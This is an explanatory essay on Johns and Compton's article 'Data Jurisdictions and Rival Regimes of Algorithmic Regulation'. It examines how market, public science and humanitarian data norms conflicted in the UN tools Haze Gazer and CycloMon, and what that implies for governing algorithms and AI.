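# "Data Jurisdictions and Rival Regimes of Algorithmic Regulation" by Fleur Johns and Caroline Compton

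## What is a data jurisdiction, and which regimes are the rivals?

A data jurisdiction is a domain of data work that has its own norms and authorises certain kinds of speech and action through its algorithms and data formats. In *Data jurisdictions and rival regimes of algorithmic regulation*, Johns and Compton (2022) use the term to compare three domains: commercial data, openly published scientific data, and the data work of aid and development agencies. Their case studies are two United Nations websites where these domains meet, Haze Gazer, which tracks smoke haze, and CycloMon, which tracks cyclones. They argue that contested norms spread through the everyday handling of data, and that the sites' users can hardly see where those norms conflict.

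Fleur Johns, a scholar of international law, was then a professor at UNSW Sydney. She is now dean of the University of Sydney's law school, according to the university's *Professor Fleur Johns* page. Caroline Compton uses ethnographic methods to study how legal and other normative systems operate, according to UNSW's *Dr Caroline Compton* page. The two worked together on a publicly funded project about data science in humanitarian work. The UN's data lab in Jakarta was a partner in that project, as the UNSW Allens Hub's *Hub members collaborate with Jakarta Lab of UN Global Pulse* (2019) reported. The same lab built Haze Gazer and CycloMon, so Johns and Compton were writing about a collaborator's products.

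The same article appears under several dates. The preprint is dated 18 December 2019, though library catalogues list it as Johns and Compton (2020). *Regulation & Governance* published the final version online on 20 December 2019, so some later works cite Johns and Compton (2019). The journal then printed it in 2022, in volume 16, issue 1, pages 63–84.

### Algorithmic regulation

The article belongs to a special issue on algorithmic regulation edited by Karen Yeung and Lena Ulbricht. Announcing the issue, Dela Cruz (2021) described its aim as investigating and refining that concept, which Yeung had set out in the same journal in 2017. In their introduction, *Algorithmic regulation*, Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) trace the project to a four-day retreat in October 2017 and to conference panels in Lausanne the following summer. They include Johns and Compton among the contributors who offer a concept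 to set beside Yeung's.

Yeung defines algorithmic regulation as the deliberate use of algorithmic decision-making to manage risk or alter behaviour in pursuit of a preset goal. Because the use must be deliberate, the definition excludes the unplanned effects that algorithms also have on social life.

Yeung builds on the work of the regulation scholar Julia Black, who treats regulation as a control loop with three functions. The regulator sets a standard, gathers information about whether people or things meet it, and intervenes when they do not. Writers at the London School of Economics call the parts "directors", "detectors" and "effectors". Uber's app for drivers, which another article in the special issue examines, has all three. The company decides what counts as acceptable conduct, the app measures each driver's compliance, and drivers who fall short risk losing access to the platform.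 Ulbricht and Yeung report that non-compliance is almost impossible in practice, despite Uber's public claims about its drivers' autonomy.

Algorithmic regulation can mean regulation *by* algorithms, as in the Uber case, or regulation *of* algorithms, where a legislature or agency limits what automated systems may do, as the European Union does in its data protection law and its AI Act. Yeung's 2017 article focused on the first meaning. The editors deliberately kept the ambiguity because the two are often entangled. For example, a system that screens air passengers regulates their movement, and its designers may also have built privacy rules into it.

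Haze Gazer and CycloMon fit Yeung's concept badly. Ulbricht and Yeung point out that the sites show users where haze or a cyclone is but neither recommend nor carry out any decision, so "algorithmic surveillance" would be a better name. But they concede that someone has to make many judgements to turn raw data into a readable map, and that those judgements determine what users see and how they are likely to understand it. Johns and Compton call all three of their domains "domains of algorithmic regulation". They evidently use the phrase more broadly than Yeung did, to include norms that reach people through data even where no system decides anything.

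To explain the difference, the editors compare an algorithmic system to a factory and data to its raw material. Yeung's concept concerns what happens inside the factory and largely assumes the supply of raw material. Johns and Compton start with that supply, asking where the data came from and what norms came with it. Ulbricht and Yeung admit that the comparison is rough, since a digital factory also makes new data out of old and feeds the results back into its own system.

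### Jurisdiction in the ordinary sense

In law, jurisdiction is authority over some set of people, places or matters. It is commonly understood as the legal authority of states to set and enforce rules, as Ryngaert (2019) explains in *Jurisdiction*, a chapter on the concept in international law. Lawyers divide that authority into three parts. When a parliament bans the burning of peatland, it exercises prescriptive jurisdiction. The court that tries a plantation company under the ban exercises adjudicatory jurisdiction, and the officials who collect a fine from the company exercise enforcement jurisdiction.

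States usually claim this authority over a territory. The medieval jurist Baldus de Ubaldis wrote that jurisdiction and territory go together like mist and a swamp, and international lawyers still tend to presume that a state may regulate at home but must justify regulating abroad. According to Ryngaert, territory became the dominant basis for jurisdiction only in the sixteenth century, when detailed maps helped rulers build efficient bureaucracies. Before that, members of a tribe or community often remained under its law wherever they went. Merchant guilds and the Church ran systems of this kind well into the modern age.

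Present-day law still recognises grounds for jurisdiction other than territory. COHUBICOL's *Jurisdiction*, a working definition from a research project on computational law, lists personal status, subject matter and the effects of an action alongside territory. Ryngaert thinks it reasonable to expect that private and often virtual communities will rival the state as makers and enforcers of rules during this century. Johns and Compton's idea of a jurisdiction without a territory or a state is therefore unusual but not entirely new.

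### The definition, clause by clause

Ulbricht and Yeung describe the concept of a data jurisdiction as applying legal ideas of jurisdiction to how organisations with particular aims and commitments collect data. Johns and Compton define the term in their abstract, and each clause of their definition departs from the ordinary legal meaning of jurisdiction in a different way.

Johns and Compton define jurisdictions as "domains of data assemblage and algorithmic development". These are marked out by the activity of gathering data and building algorithms, rather than by territory as in the law of states, so one website can lie inside several at once. The closest legal parallel is probably the older, personal kind of jurisdiction, in which a merchant remained under the law of his guild as he moved from port to port. On Johns and Compton's account, the norms of the people who produced a dataset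 similarly follow it into any project that uses it.

These domains "tend to propagate distinct normative claims and concerns". Normative claims are about what people ought to do, and the abstract indicates that here they concern data, its uses, and the people who use it. Examples are claims about who may see a record, what counts as misuse, and what makes a record good enough to act on. States normally prescribe rules in a text with a date and an author, but a norm can propagate without either, simply because people keep working with data that presuppose it. Since the domains only "tend to" propagate distinct claims, a few exceptions would not refute the description.

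Johns and Compton write that a data jurisdiction also "authorize[s] particular types of speech and action", which is where the concept is closest to law. A judge's words can send someone to prison only because the judge has jurisdiction. The Routledge book *Jurisdiction* (2012) describes jurisdiction as "the speech of law", without which law would have neither voice nor authority. Data can authorize speech and action in a similar way. To take an example that isn't from the paper, an air quality index converts measurements of several pollutants into one number and a label such as "unhealthy". An official who knows no chemistry can then cite the index to declare the air unhealthy and close the schools. A resident who says the smoke is unbearable may be just as right, but the index doesn't take that statement into account.

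All this happens "through algorithmic operations and data formatting". Sorting rules, units, categories, and fields that a user must or cannot fill in take the place of the state's statutes and courts. A format can exclude a statement as effectively as a prohibition, and less visibly, because the person whose statement does not fit may never learn that anyone made a choice.

Johns and Compton keep the idea of several authorities, each with its own norms and its own power to say whose words and acts count. They drop the state, the territory, and the separate offices for making, judging and enforcing rules. They also drop the means of settling overlapping claims, which has larger consequences. When the claims of two states overlap, there is law to deal with it, and COHUBICOL notes that a national or international court can decide which claim prevails. Ryngaert adds that the preference for territory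 has kept rival claims fairly rare. Data jurisdictions have no borders to keep them apart, and the definition provides for no court above them, so overlap becomes normal and nobody in particular is responsible for resolving it.

The definition is also very wide. Hospitals and banks have their own data formats and their own ideas of proper use, so each could presumably count as a data jurisdiction. The abstract gives no test for where one domain stops and the next begins. Johns and Compton call their three examples "archetypal", which suggests that they mean them as model types for sorting out mixed cases. Model types can be useful for this without having clear boundaries, but whoever does the sorting has to use a good deal of judgement.

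### The three types

The abstract describes the three types as "each oriented toward different purposes", and is more forthcoming about some purposes than others.

- **Market jurisdictions** are the domain of commercial data. In the two UN projects, data from Twitter and other social media represent this type.
- **Public science jurisdictions** are the domain of openly published scientific data. Their representatives are data from NASA's Earth Observatory, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and Air Quality Index China (AQICN).
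- **Jurisdictions of humanitarianism** are the domain of aid and development work. Haze Gazer and CycloMon represent this type themselves, as UN projects meant to serve the aims of development and humanitarian professionals and to enlarge what those professionals can do.

The market and science domains enter the projects with the material that Twitter and NASA supply, while the third type, the humanitarian domain, comes from the status and purpose of the projects themselves. A post about smoke can therefore begin under commercial norms and end up serving a humanitarian purpose with its text unchanged.

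Johns and Compton hold that the three types require "quite divergent normative commitments", and Ulbricht and Yeung likewise say that each has its own norms and logic. Neither the abstract nor the editors' introduction lists those norms type by type, but an invented case gives some idea of how they could conflict. Suppose a resident posts a complaint about smoke and names the street. The post is an asset to the social media company, which may want to control access to it and charge for that access. A scientist who relies on the post as evidence would want it published in full, so that others can check the result. An aid worker might want the street removed, because in some places people who complain in public about fires put themselves at risk. Each of the three has a respectable reason, and a website that displays the post has to favour one of them, even if its designers never discussed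 the choice.

### The rivals

These three domains are the "rival regimes" of the title, not the United States, the European Union and China. A reader could easily expect those three powers, because in ordinary legal and commercial usage the jurisdiction of data means which country's law applies to it. Other studies address that subject. Arner, Castellano and Selga (2023), for example, find in *The Transnational Data Governance Problem* that the three powers' positions are irreconcilable.

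Johns and Compton call domains "rival" when their requirements for the same project conflict. The United States and China appear in their abstract only in the names of data sources, and the data jurisdictions cross national lines. NOAA and Air Quality Index China both belong to the jurisdiction of public science, while Twitter, which is American like NOAA, belongs to a different one.

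## What were Haze Gazer and CycloMon, and whose data did they combine?

Haze Gazer combined satellite, weather and population data with social media posts to map the smoke from burning land in Indonesia. CycloMon applied the same design to cyclones in the South Pacific. Pulse Lab Jakarta built both tools. The UN and Indonesia's planning ministry opened this data innovation lab in 2012.

### Why officials wanted faster data

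Much of Indonesia's worst smoke comes from peat, the partly rotted plant matter that builds up in swamp forests. Smallholders and plantation companies burn land to clear it, and the fire can spread into metres of peat below. A fire management specialist told Forests News that peat burns even when it is 55 percent water. Fires below the surface are difficult and expensive to fight.

Drought makes the fires worse. During the El Niño of 2014–2015, haze closed schools, disrupted transport and damaged people's health. Local haze typically becomes a national disaster in less than 24 hours, according to UN Global Pulse's *Stories of Change*, an account of its own work that the lab commissioned in 2018. The smoke also drifts to Singapore and Malaysia.

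Officials' information often lagged behind the smoke. They relied on hotspots, places where satellites detect unusual heat, but the national space agency's hotspot data arrived only every six hours and could give false alarms for haze. The meteorological agency measured air quality once a day and sent the results by text message or email. Population statistics showed where people normally lived, but not whether they had left or how they were coping.

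Twitter looked like a way to fill the gap, since it had more than 20 million users in Indonesia. A UN office that coordinated work on deforestation proposed studying haze through social media, and the President's office also invited the lab to work on the problem. In its early days the lab relied almost solely on social media data, according to Pulse Lab Jakarta's *Accelerating Analytic Partnerships for Development and Humanitarian Action* (2022).

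### From tweets to a dashboard

The lab began in 2014 with a feasibility study of 113,000 tweets. DataSift provided access to the tweets, and Crimson Hexagon, a social media analytics firm, collected, stored and classified them. According to Pulse Lab Jakarta's *Project Repository*, Indonesians tweeted significantly more about haze during and immediately after major fires. This is stronger evidence that people tweet about haze when it occurs than that their tweets could warn officials of a fire they did not already know about.

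A larger study, using 29 million tweets, followed in 2015. Kibanov, Stumme and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Social Media to Inform Peatland Fire and Haze Disaster Management*, compared fire hotspots from NASA satellites with almost all the GPS-tagged tweets sent from Sumatra in 2014. They wanted to know whether the two datasets rose and fell together, and whether people changed their movements in severe haze.

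To study movement, the researchers used three measures, which Amin, Rheza and Lee (2017), in *Better Situational Information on Haze Crises in Southeast Asia*, describe:

- The **centroid** is the average latitude and longitude of a user's activity.
- The **distance** is the straight line between two centroids.
- The **spread** compares the position of each post with the centroid.

Suppose a woman usually tweets from her home, her office and a market, all within a few kilometres of each other. If her centroid moves 200 kilometres during a haze episode, she has probably left town. If it hardly moves but her tweets cluster more tightly around it, she is probably staying indoors.

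The researchers found that some users moved far away during severe haze, while others stayed at home and made fewer short trips. The lab also compared these movements with air quality data and found that people tended to avoid the worst areas and go where the air was better. But the method covers only people who tweet with their location switched on. In its assessment of nine haze-prone provinces, the government found little or no Twitter activity in two, although Facebook was popular in all nine.

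The lab later tried to extend the work to Singapore with mobile phone data, which record movement in finer detail. The data covered May to July 2017, when air quality stayed moderate to good, so Amin and colleagues found no significant change in people's movements.

Meanwhile the lab had stopped relying on Crimson Hexagon, because the service was expensive and gave no access to the raw tweets the lab needed to study behaviour. With help from an expert at KAIST, a South Korean university, the lab built its own language-processing toolkit, including a keyword tool named Statistical Iterative Learning of Keywords, or SILK. The lab developed a list of haze-related words with SILK and used it to pick out relevant messages, so a tweet that complained of smoke in other words would not have counted. For the Singapore version, the list covered causes, events, effects and emergency responses in Indonesian,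 Malay and English.

The national disaster agency asked how far people could see through the haze, so the lab experimented with another layer of data, photographs on Twitter. It found that people posted more of them when the haze was worse. The photographs could help the agency decide whether to close schools or airports. According to the OECD's *Haze Gazer*, the President's office supplied a further layer, complaints from the government's online service LAPOR!.

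Some experiments failed. The public uploaded few videos, though the lab kept the feature. The lab also tried to turn local radio broadcasts into searchable text with Google's speech recognition. The OECD entry, from August 2016, presents this as a solved problem, but according to the 2018 account, staff later said that the results were unreliable and that they had lacked the capacity to fix them.

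### The public site

The lab launched the public version of Haze Gazer at the UN World Data Forum in January 2017. According to PreventionWeb's *Scaling up haze gazer*, the lab hoped the site would first engage citizens more, then empower them, and eventually make local communities more resilient. Visitors could switch map layers on and off. Hotspots over a population map gave a sense of how many people a fire might affect, and hotspots over a wind map suggested where the smoke would go.

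By 2018 the site had received about 23,000 page views. Almost half of its users were in the United States, but users in Indonesia and Singapore stayed longest and viewed the most pages. The "news" and "report" features had not been updated since 2016, before the public launch.

The lab admitted that it had asked citizens for little direct input on the early design and had relied on what it called a "common sense approach". The dashboard looked crowded and boxy because it was designed mainly for the staff of the President's situation room, where the government installed its own version. The lab considered making a simpler dashboard for the public but had neither the time nor the staff. A mobile version, meant to encourage local residents to contribute, produced disappointing results in a brief field test in 2016.

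UN Global Pulse partly attributes the weak promotion of the mobile version to a lack of major haze after 2014. That date must be wrong, because a case study on the site concerns the 2015 haze in Kalimantan. But there was no significant haze in 2016 or 2017. In 2016 the lab received permission to use live tweets, so by the 2018 account it had been unable to test them in the kind of crisis it had built the tool for.

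### Whose data?

The table applies Johns and Compton's three types to Haze Gazer's layers. Their abstract does not assign the material in the last two rows to any of the three types.

| Layer | Source | Data jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Fire hotspots | NASA satellites, including through the Global Forest Watch platform | Public science |
| Wind direction | A forecasting centre of the US agency NOAA | Public science |
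| Air quality | The World Air Quality Index project (AQICN) | Public science |
| Posts, photographs and videos | Twitter, Instagram and YouTube | Market |
| Complaints and population figures | Indonesian government | Not assigned |
| Schools and hospitals | OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain | Not assigned |

The humanitarian jurisdiction has no row because the whole map served a humanitarian purpose. It also had its own rules, under which Pulse Lab Jakarta committed to using only data obtained lawfully and fairly, respecting people's reasonable expectations of privacy, and taking greater care in research on vulnerable groups.

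The clearest example of the commercial rules is the lab's agreement with Twitter, which barred the lab from sharing raw tweets with anyone outside the UN. The ban covered the Indonesian government, even though it was a partner in the lab and its officials were the tool's main intended users. The President's office could still use the analysis on the public site, such as a chart of how many people were tweeting about smoke, but the lab could not give the office the underlying tweets.

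The agreement made the analysis harder to check. An official who suspected that the keyword list had picked up jokes or old news could not ask the lab for the messages and count again, a kind of checking that is normal in public science. But the same restriction may have protected people who used Twitter to criticise the government's response to the fires. A commercial rule and a humanitarian concern for privacy could both lead to withholding the messages, and both conflicted with scientific openness.

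### One haze event, layer by layer

The crisis in Riau, a province of Sumatra, in February and March 2014 shows how the layers fit together. It happened before Haze Gazer existed, but the lab studied it and later made it one of the site's case studies. The sequence below combines tweets from Riau with general patterns the lab found across its haze data.

When a satellite detects heat, a hotspot appears on the map, showing an official where something may be burning. The hotspot data come from public science. The official can use the wind layer to estimate where the smoke will go, and the air quality layer to see whether it has reached a place with a monitoring station, without relying on reports from anyone in Riau.

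In haze areas, tweets peaked a day or two after the hotspots emerged. The lab discussed this delay at a 2016 workshop with UNICEF and others, where the explanation was that haze affects people gradually, while a satellite registers a fire almost at once. An official who saw many hotspots and few tweets would be wrong to conclude that people were unaffected. In Riau, people tweeted mostly about the status of the fires and the government's support, information a satellite cannot provide.

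The movement data were harder to interpret, though the coordinates of the tweets were accurate. Some people seemed to be travelling into areas of severe haze, such as Kampar. Citizens explained that in times of haze many people seek out their families, even if that means enduring the smoke together. The lab needed this explanation, because an analyst who assumed that people flee smoke might have taken the movement for an error, or for a sign that the air in Kampar was better.

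### CycloMon and its successor

By early 2017 the lab was planning to apply Haze Gazer to cyclones in the Pacific. Its engineering team was small and reused earlier platforms where it could, so CycloMon had the same system architecture but mapped cyclones instead of haze. Users could choose a period and a country, then see each cyclone's path and wind speed. According to Pulse Lab Jakarta, the platform also monitored how people responded on social media before, during and after a cyclone. It therefore combined physical measurements with commercial data much as Haze Gazer did, but for different countries.

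Reusing the architecture saved work, but it also meant assuming that social media posts are a useful guide to local conditions. The lab had good reason to assume this in Indonesia, which had millions of Twitter users, but the studies from Indonesia don't establish that it is also true of small Pacific island states.

The lab then began turning CycloMon into DisasterMon, a platform for several kinds of disaster. GovInsider's *How Indonesia plans to use data for disaster response* describes a prototype that the lab demonstrated with the 2018 earthquake in Palu, Sulawesi. The prototype estimated journey times by road and displayed population and poverty figures. It also extracted the numbers of dead, injured and evacuated people from tweets, using only accounts that Twitter had verified. This was a sensible defence against rumours, but it meant that Twitter's decisions about whom to verify also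 determined whose reports of casualties reached the map.

In 2023 Pulse Lab Jakarta became a regional hub, UN Global Pulse Asia Pacific. UN Global Pulse announced that Indonesia had agreed to support the hub until 2026 and that Australia had pledged A$1 million for its first year. According to UN Indonesia (2023), the hub planned projects across the region that would combine data with foresight and behavioural science. It is unclear whether Haze Gazer or CycloMon still runs.

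Collecting tweets on a large scale would now be more expensive for a tool of this kind, because Twitter, which became X in 2023, ended free access to its data interface that year. The lab had its own agreement, so the change may have affected it differently from other users. X also made the verification badge a feature of paid subscriptions. A filter like DisasterMon's would still find accounts with badges, but a badge would no longer mean that the company had judged the account notable.

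## What does the article argue, and does the argument hold?

Johns and Compton make two arguments about Haze Gazer and CycloMon, one about how norms spread through data and the other about what happens when several sets of norms meet in one project. Their abstract gives the conclusions but only some of the reasons, so any step-by-step version is partly a reconstruction. Published criticism is scarce. Ulbricht and Yeung object to the choice of cases, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the arguments with UN Global Pulse's 2018 account of Haze Gazer, so every comparison with that account here is the writer's own.

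### How everyday use spreads norms

The first argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Data reach people in formats, and through infrastructure, that carry assumptions about what the data are for and who should use them.
2. Some of these assumptions are contentious.
3. The formats and infrastructure look harmless, so people who work with them every day seldom question the assumptions.
4. People who keep working under an assumption tend to accept it.
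5. Contentious norms therefore spread as much through everyday data use as through open argument or endorsement.

Johns and Compton draw the strong conclusion that norms are "prioritized, spread, and imbibed" in this way, meaning that users absorb them as well as comply with them.

The lab's practice supports the third step. According to UN Global Pulse, the lab made Haze Gazer resemble the systems that government departments already used. Its staff said they could then add other data, which officials "would be more willing to absorb". An official in the President's office also advised the lab to show government a working product, because training civil servants achieved little. So a familiar tool could bring tweets into official work before anyone had decided whether tweets were good evidence.

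But lab staff recalled disputes over the credibility of social media data, mainly about whether the data were valid and represented the population. When handing over Haze Gazer, the lab also taught officials where the data came from and why the lab had chosen them.

VAMPIRE, a map of drought and food insecurity that the lab built with the UN's World Food Programme, drew more open argument and endorsement. The agencies that write Indonesia's quarterly food security bulletins frequently debated VAMPIRE's data. The agriculture ministry sent people into the field to check the bulletins, and a ministerial directive listed VAMPIRE among the sources that agencies should consult.

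Norms can also come from contracts. The clearest commercial norm in Haze Gazer, the ban on sharing raw tweets, came from the lab's written agreement with Twitter, not from a data format. In a review of Johns's 2023 book *#Help*, the political scientist Wong (2024) stresses how far such contracts bind humanitarian organisations to technology companies. She contrasts these tangled agreements with the clean, colour-coded interfaces that users see. The lab had to agree to Twitter's rule explicitly, but a visitor to the website could be affected by it for months without knowing it existed.

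The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that everyday use is one of several ways contentious norms spread. To show that it matters "as much" as open argument, Johns and Compton would need a way to compare the two, and the abstract offers none. The fourth step of their argument is also doubtful, because an official can use a dataset for years without coming to share its producer's priorities.

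### What happens where jurisdictions meet

The second argument concerns projects that combine several kinds of data:

1. The market, public science and humanitarian jurisdictions demand quite different normative commitments.
2. Haze Gazer and CycloMon bring all three together.
3. The commitments therefore conflict at some points in these projects.
4. People who use the sites from day to day can hardly see the conflicts.
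5. Blind spots about the responsible use of algorithms therefore tend to emerge where the jurisdictions meet.

Ulbricht and Yeung read this as an argument that the overlap spreads responsibility among several parties and makes each less accountable. Neither they nor the abstract gives an example, but an invented one shows how this could happen. Suppose a false hotspot and a burst of old tweets lead an official to send a fire crew to the wrong village, and another village burns. NASA can reply that it published its data for general use, and Twitter that it never vouched for what people posted. The lab can say that it only displayed both, and the official that the map came from the UN. All four replies are reasonable, and the people whose village burned are left with nobody to hold accountable.

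Good intentions may make matters worse by reducing scrutiny. Ulbricht and Yeung note that private companies "volunteer" data for humanitarian projects, and they credit Johns and Compton with the point that "not-for-profit" then implies "little scrutiny". They add that blurred responsibility can ease political tensions but may also conflict with the commitments behind humanitarian work.

The editors' conclusion doesn't depend on the fourth step. Everyone involved in a project might see a conflict and still have no procedure for deciding who must resolve it. Evidence that some users noticed the conflicts would therefore weaken Johns and Compton's claim about blind spots, but not necessarily the editors' claim about accountability.

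### Did the tools regulate anyone?

Ulbricht and Yeung object that the sites make no decisions or recommendations and are therefore "algorithmic surveillance" rather than algorithmic regulation. They contrast the sites with a system that searches bank-transfer data for signs of terrorist financing and flags suspicious people for security officials to investigate.

The editors weaken this objection themselves. They concede that a display depends on its makers' judgements and that Yeung never specified what counts as a "decision". Yeung's 2017 abstract also covers systems that "prompt refinement" of how something operates, not only those that change it automatically. A map that regularly prompts officials to intervene might therefore qualify as algorithmic regulation.

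Haze Gazer seems to have done this once the Indonesian government was using it. The President's office made the tool's Twitter channel part of the national early warning system, which it ran from the President's situation room. The office said it added about 600 features to Haze Gazer's algorithm. It also compared the tool's output with readings from three satellites, and treated a location as a hotspot when they all agreed. The office acknowledged using the data to support enforcement.

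The arrangement had the three functions that Yeung, following Black, expects of regulation. The President set a standard by threatening to dismiss police and military chiefs in fire-prone areas if fires broke out. The early warning system gathered information on fires and who was responding to them. Officials could intervene by alerting the disaster agency, reviewing a local government's performance or, if the President meant the threat, dismissing a chief. People carried out the interventions, but tweets and satellite data helped them decide where to look.

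The office also drew conclusions from missing tweets. If nobody in an area tweeted about haze, the office reasoned that local authorities might not have dealt with the problem, and it could pass this information to the disaster agency. Alternatively, the local government might have invested too little in disaster management, and the office could advise the central government to compare the area's budget with its actual spending.

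A third possibility is that few people there use Twitter, as the government itself had found in two of the nine provinces it assessed. Silence is evidence of neglect only if it is more likely in a neglected area than in a well-served one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in an area with many Twitter users the chance of hearing nothing is 50 percent if the authorities have neglected the area and 10 percent if they have not. Silence is then five times as likely under neglect, and an official has reason to investigate. In an area with hardly any users, the chances might be 99 and 98 percent, so silence is almost no evidence of neglect. Neglect could even make silence less likely, since people whose government has abandoned them may well complain more.

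Officials knew about the gap in coverage and added Facebook posts and online newspapers for places such as Aceh, where people used social media less. This helped, but an area with few internet users and no local newspaper could still look neglected because it produced few posts. The reach of a few commercial services would then affect which local governments came under review. This is probably the best example of Johns and Compton's first argument. The assumption that a well-run district produces posts about haze is contentious, and it could enter government practice along with the data.

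It is unclear how much Haze Gazer mattered. The lab commissioned the 2018 account, which relies heavily on what officials said about their own work. Decisions made with the early warning system were secret, and lab staff admitted they did not really know how the government used Haze Gazer. Politics also affected the response. Officials said they considered whether a region could use funds well and whether its leaders were willing to act, and that regions meeting both conditions counted as political allies and were more likely to receive help. Officials may sometimes have used Haze Gazer to justify decisions they would have made anyway.

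"Algorithmic surveillance" fairly describes the public Haze Gazer site and probably CycloMon. It is too weak a term for the early warning system, in which officials used tweets to judge other officials' performance. Ulbricht and Yeung treated the sites as displays and did not discuss this use of tweets. The United Kingdom Climate Change Unit, which supports work against fires in Indonesia, used even the public Haze Gazer site as one of several sources to check the effects of policies such as a fire ban in Jambi province.

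### Who could see the conflicts?

Indonesia's disaster agency is a counterexample to the claim that users can hardly see the conflicts. It had helped to test Haze Gazer, and its officials were very interested in the data. But some government agencies are not allowed to base decisions on "unreliable" sources, which here meant any source outside the government. The disaster agency was supposed to get its satellite data from the national space agency and its wind and rainfall data from the meteorological agency. The lab tried to include as much government data as it could, but Haze Gazer still used data from NASA and Twitter, so the disaster agency could not use it officially.

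These officials were well aware of a conflict, but it was over the state's authority to decide which data its agencies may rely on, not between commerce, science and humanitarian work. NASA's hotspots met the standards of public science, and Haze Gazer used them for a humanitarian purpose, yet the disaster agency had to treat them as unreliable because of where they came from.

Johns and Compton do not include state authority among their three types. In their defence, they promise in the abstract to compare only "some approaches" to regulation, and they do not claim there that the three types are exhaustive. Their definition would also allow them to add a state jurisdiction. Still, the omission is surprising, given how closely the Indonesian government was involved in Haze Gazer.

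Johns gave the state more attention in her later work. In *Digital Humanitarianism* (Ravn and Johns, 2024), an interview about her 2023 book, she describes a "standard of datafication", under which states increasingly have to prove their competence by collecting and using digital data, and those with too little data risk accusations of incompetence. Johns is describing how others judge states, but the President's office seems to have judged local governments similarly when it treated missing tweets as a possible sign of neglect.

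The disaster agency is only a partial counterexample to the second argument. Its officials knew about the conflict from their agency's own rules, which were not on the map. A member of the public who saw a NASA hotspot next to Indonesian population figures had no reason to suspect that a government agency could officially use only one of them.

Some of the government's rules also made the conflict harder for outsiders to see. The President's office was willing to use foreign and commercial data in its decisions, but an official said it could not refer to such sources in public. Citizens could therefore be affected by a decision without learning that tweets or NASA data had contributed to it.

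The people who wrote the tweets probably had the least chance of seeing a conflict. A resident of Riau who complained about smoke would hardly have expected the complaint to contribute to a review of local spending, or to become part of a system whose data intelligence officials helped to analyse. Johns and Compton's claim is therefore more convincing for people who contribute data than for officials who use it, but it is an inference in both cases. Confirming it would require asking both groups what they understood, and the abstract mentions no such study.

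### What two tools from one lab can show

The lab built CycloMon on Haze Gazer's architecture, so the two are not independent cases. If both tools hide the same conflicts, their shared design may be the reason, rather than anything that generally happens when data jurisdictions meet. There is also little evidence about Haze Gazer in a crisis, because by 2018 the lab had not had a major haze in which to test its live tweets. The conflicts would matter most in an emergency, when officials have the strongest reasons to set aside rules about privacy or accuracy.

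Wong makes a related criticism of Johns's later book. In one chapter, Johns relies largely on MIND, another UN tool that gathers data after disasters, to argue that humanitarian work is turning from populations to digital data. Wong objects that the existence of such a tool can't establish how widespread the change is. The same reasoning applies to the 2019 article. Two related tools can show that conflicting norms may go unnoticed in a project, but not how often this happens or whether the three types would be useful for studying a hospital or a bank.

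VAMPIRE would have been a useful comparison with Haze Gazer, because it came from the same lab and served the same government. The lab had tried to estimate food prices from more than 40,000 tweets and found the method promising. But it left the estimates off VAMPIRE's map because social media users were concentrated in cities and the results gave too little information about the countryside. Haze Gazer kept its tweets despite a similar gap, perhaps because speed matters more in a fire than in a slow rise in prices. Johns and Compton could have studied both tools to examine when people notice such problems, as well as whether they do.

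### Would the remedy give users any power?

Johns and Compton propose "jurisdictional analysis of projects in operation", in which people who contribute or use data ask which jurisdictions meet in a working project and where their norms conflict. They claim only that this "may help" people take account of the differences and "potentially take a stand on" them.

For example, before the resident of Riau posts a photograph of the smoke, she might work out that Twitter controls access to it, that the lab wants its location, and that the government may use it for enforcement. She could then post it anyway, remove the location or post nothing. But if many of her neighbours also stopped posting, the President's office might take their silence as a sign that the local government was failing, so withholding their data might not stop officials from drawing conclusions about their district.

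She would also have trouble finding the necessary facts. In the interview with Ravn, Johns says she studied digital interfaces in her later book partly because readers can examine them without leaks or "backroom access". Studying interfaces works well for some questions. A visitor could see from Haze Gazer's layers that the site combined satellite data with tweets, but not what the lab had agreed with Twitter or what happened in the situation room. If lab staff did not know how the government used the tool, an ordinary user could not have worked it out from the website.

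People who know about a conflict may also be unable to change anything. A defendant who thinks a court lacks jurisdiction can object, and the court has to rule on the objection. Haze Gazer's users had no comparable procedure. Complaining to the lab might have achieved little, because the President's office took over Haze Gazer and did not work with the lab on it again. A formal procedure may not be enough either. Ulbricht and Yeung report that another article in the special issue, by Bellanova and de Goede, found security data systems very difficult to contest in practice, even where people had a formal right to redress.

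Johns is more hopeful. Ravn and Johns discuss the "footholds for counter-conduct" she finds in the inconsistencies of digital humanitarian systems, meaning openings for people to resist or redirect them. But she also says that these systems disqualify many users, including people they are meant to help, and disregard feedback that doesn't fit the intended use.

Jurisdictional analysis would probably be most useful to institutions that already have some power. The disaster agency could decline to use outside data because it had an official mandate and other sources. The lab could negotiate with Twitter, as it had done over live tweets. A clearer account of the conflicting norms might have helped either institution ask for better terms. The analysis could also help the resident of Riau understand what might happen to her photograph and complain more precisely, but she would still need someone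 with the authority and willingness to respond.

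## What does the article imply for governing AI across borders?

The most direct lesson from Johns and Compton's argument is that an agreement between governments could leave many conflicts over AI unresolved. Developers build models from data that companies, scientists and public bodies produced for different purposes, and these groups can disagree about how to use the data even when they are all subject to the same law. Any lesson for AI governance is an inference, because Johns and Compton propose no global rules for AI in their abstract and do not rank the American, European and Chinese models of regulation.

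### When states are the rivals

Arner and colleagues begin their analysis with states. In their account, data moved freely across the internet for about three decades, without an international legal framework, until governments began to extend their control over it. They trace the resulting conflicts to different "data governance styles" in the United States, the European Union and China. A style consists of a government's attitude to markets, the principles it uses to justify controlling data, and its way of regulating. The United States historically left data mostly to companies, for example, while the EU has tried to protect its citizens' rights and keep data moving inside its single market.

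Arner and colleagues suggest three remedies, which governments could combine. Two states could make a deal modelled on riparian law, which gives everyone who owns land along a river some right to its water. A coalition of states could let data circulate freely within one sector. Or many states could agree on a treaty system called a "Digital Bretton Woods", after the 1944 conference that designed the postwar monetary order, or on a less binding "Digital Stability Board".

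The sector coalition comes closest to Johns and Compton's thinking, because it is organized around a field of data work instead of a border. But norms conflicted in Haze Gazer even though it belonged to a single sector, disaster response. A coalition on disaster data would therefore have to decide which norms prevail, as well as whether the data may leave the country.

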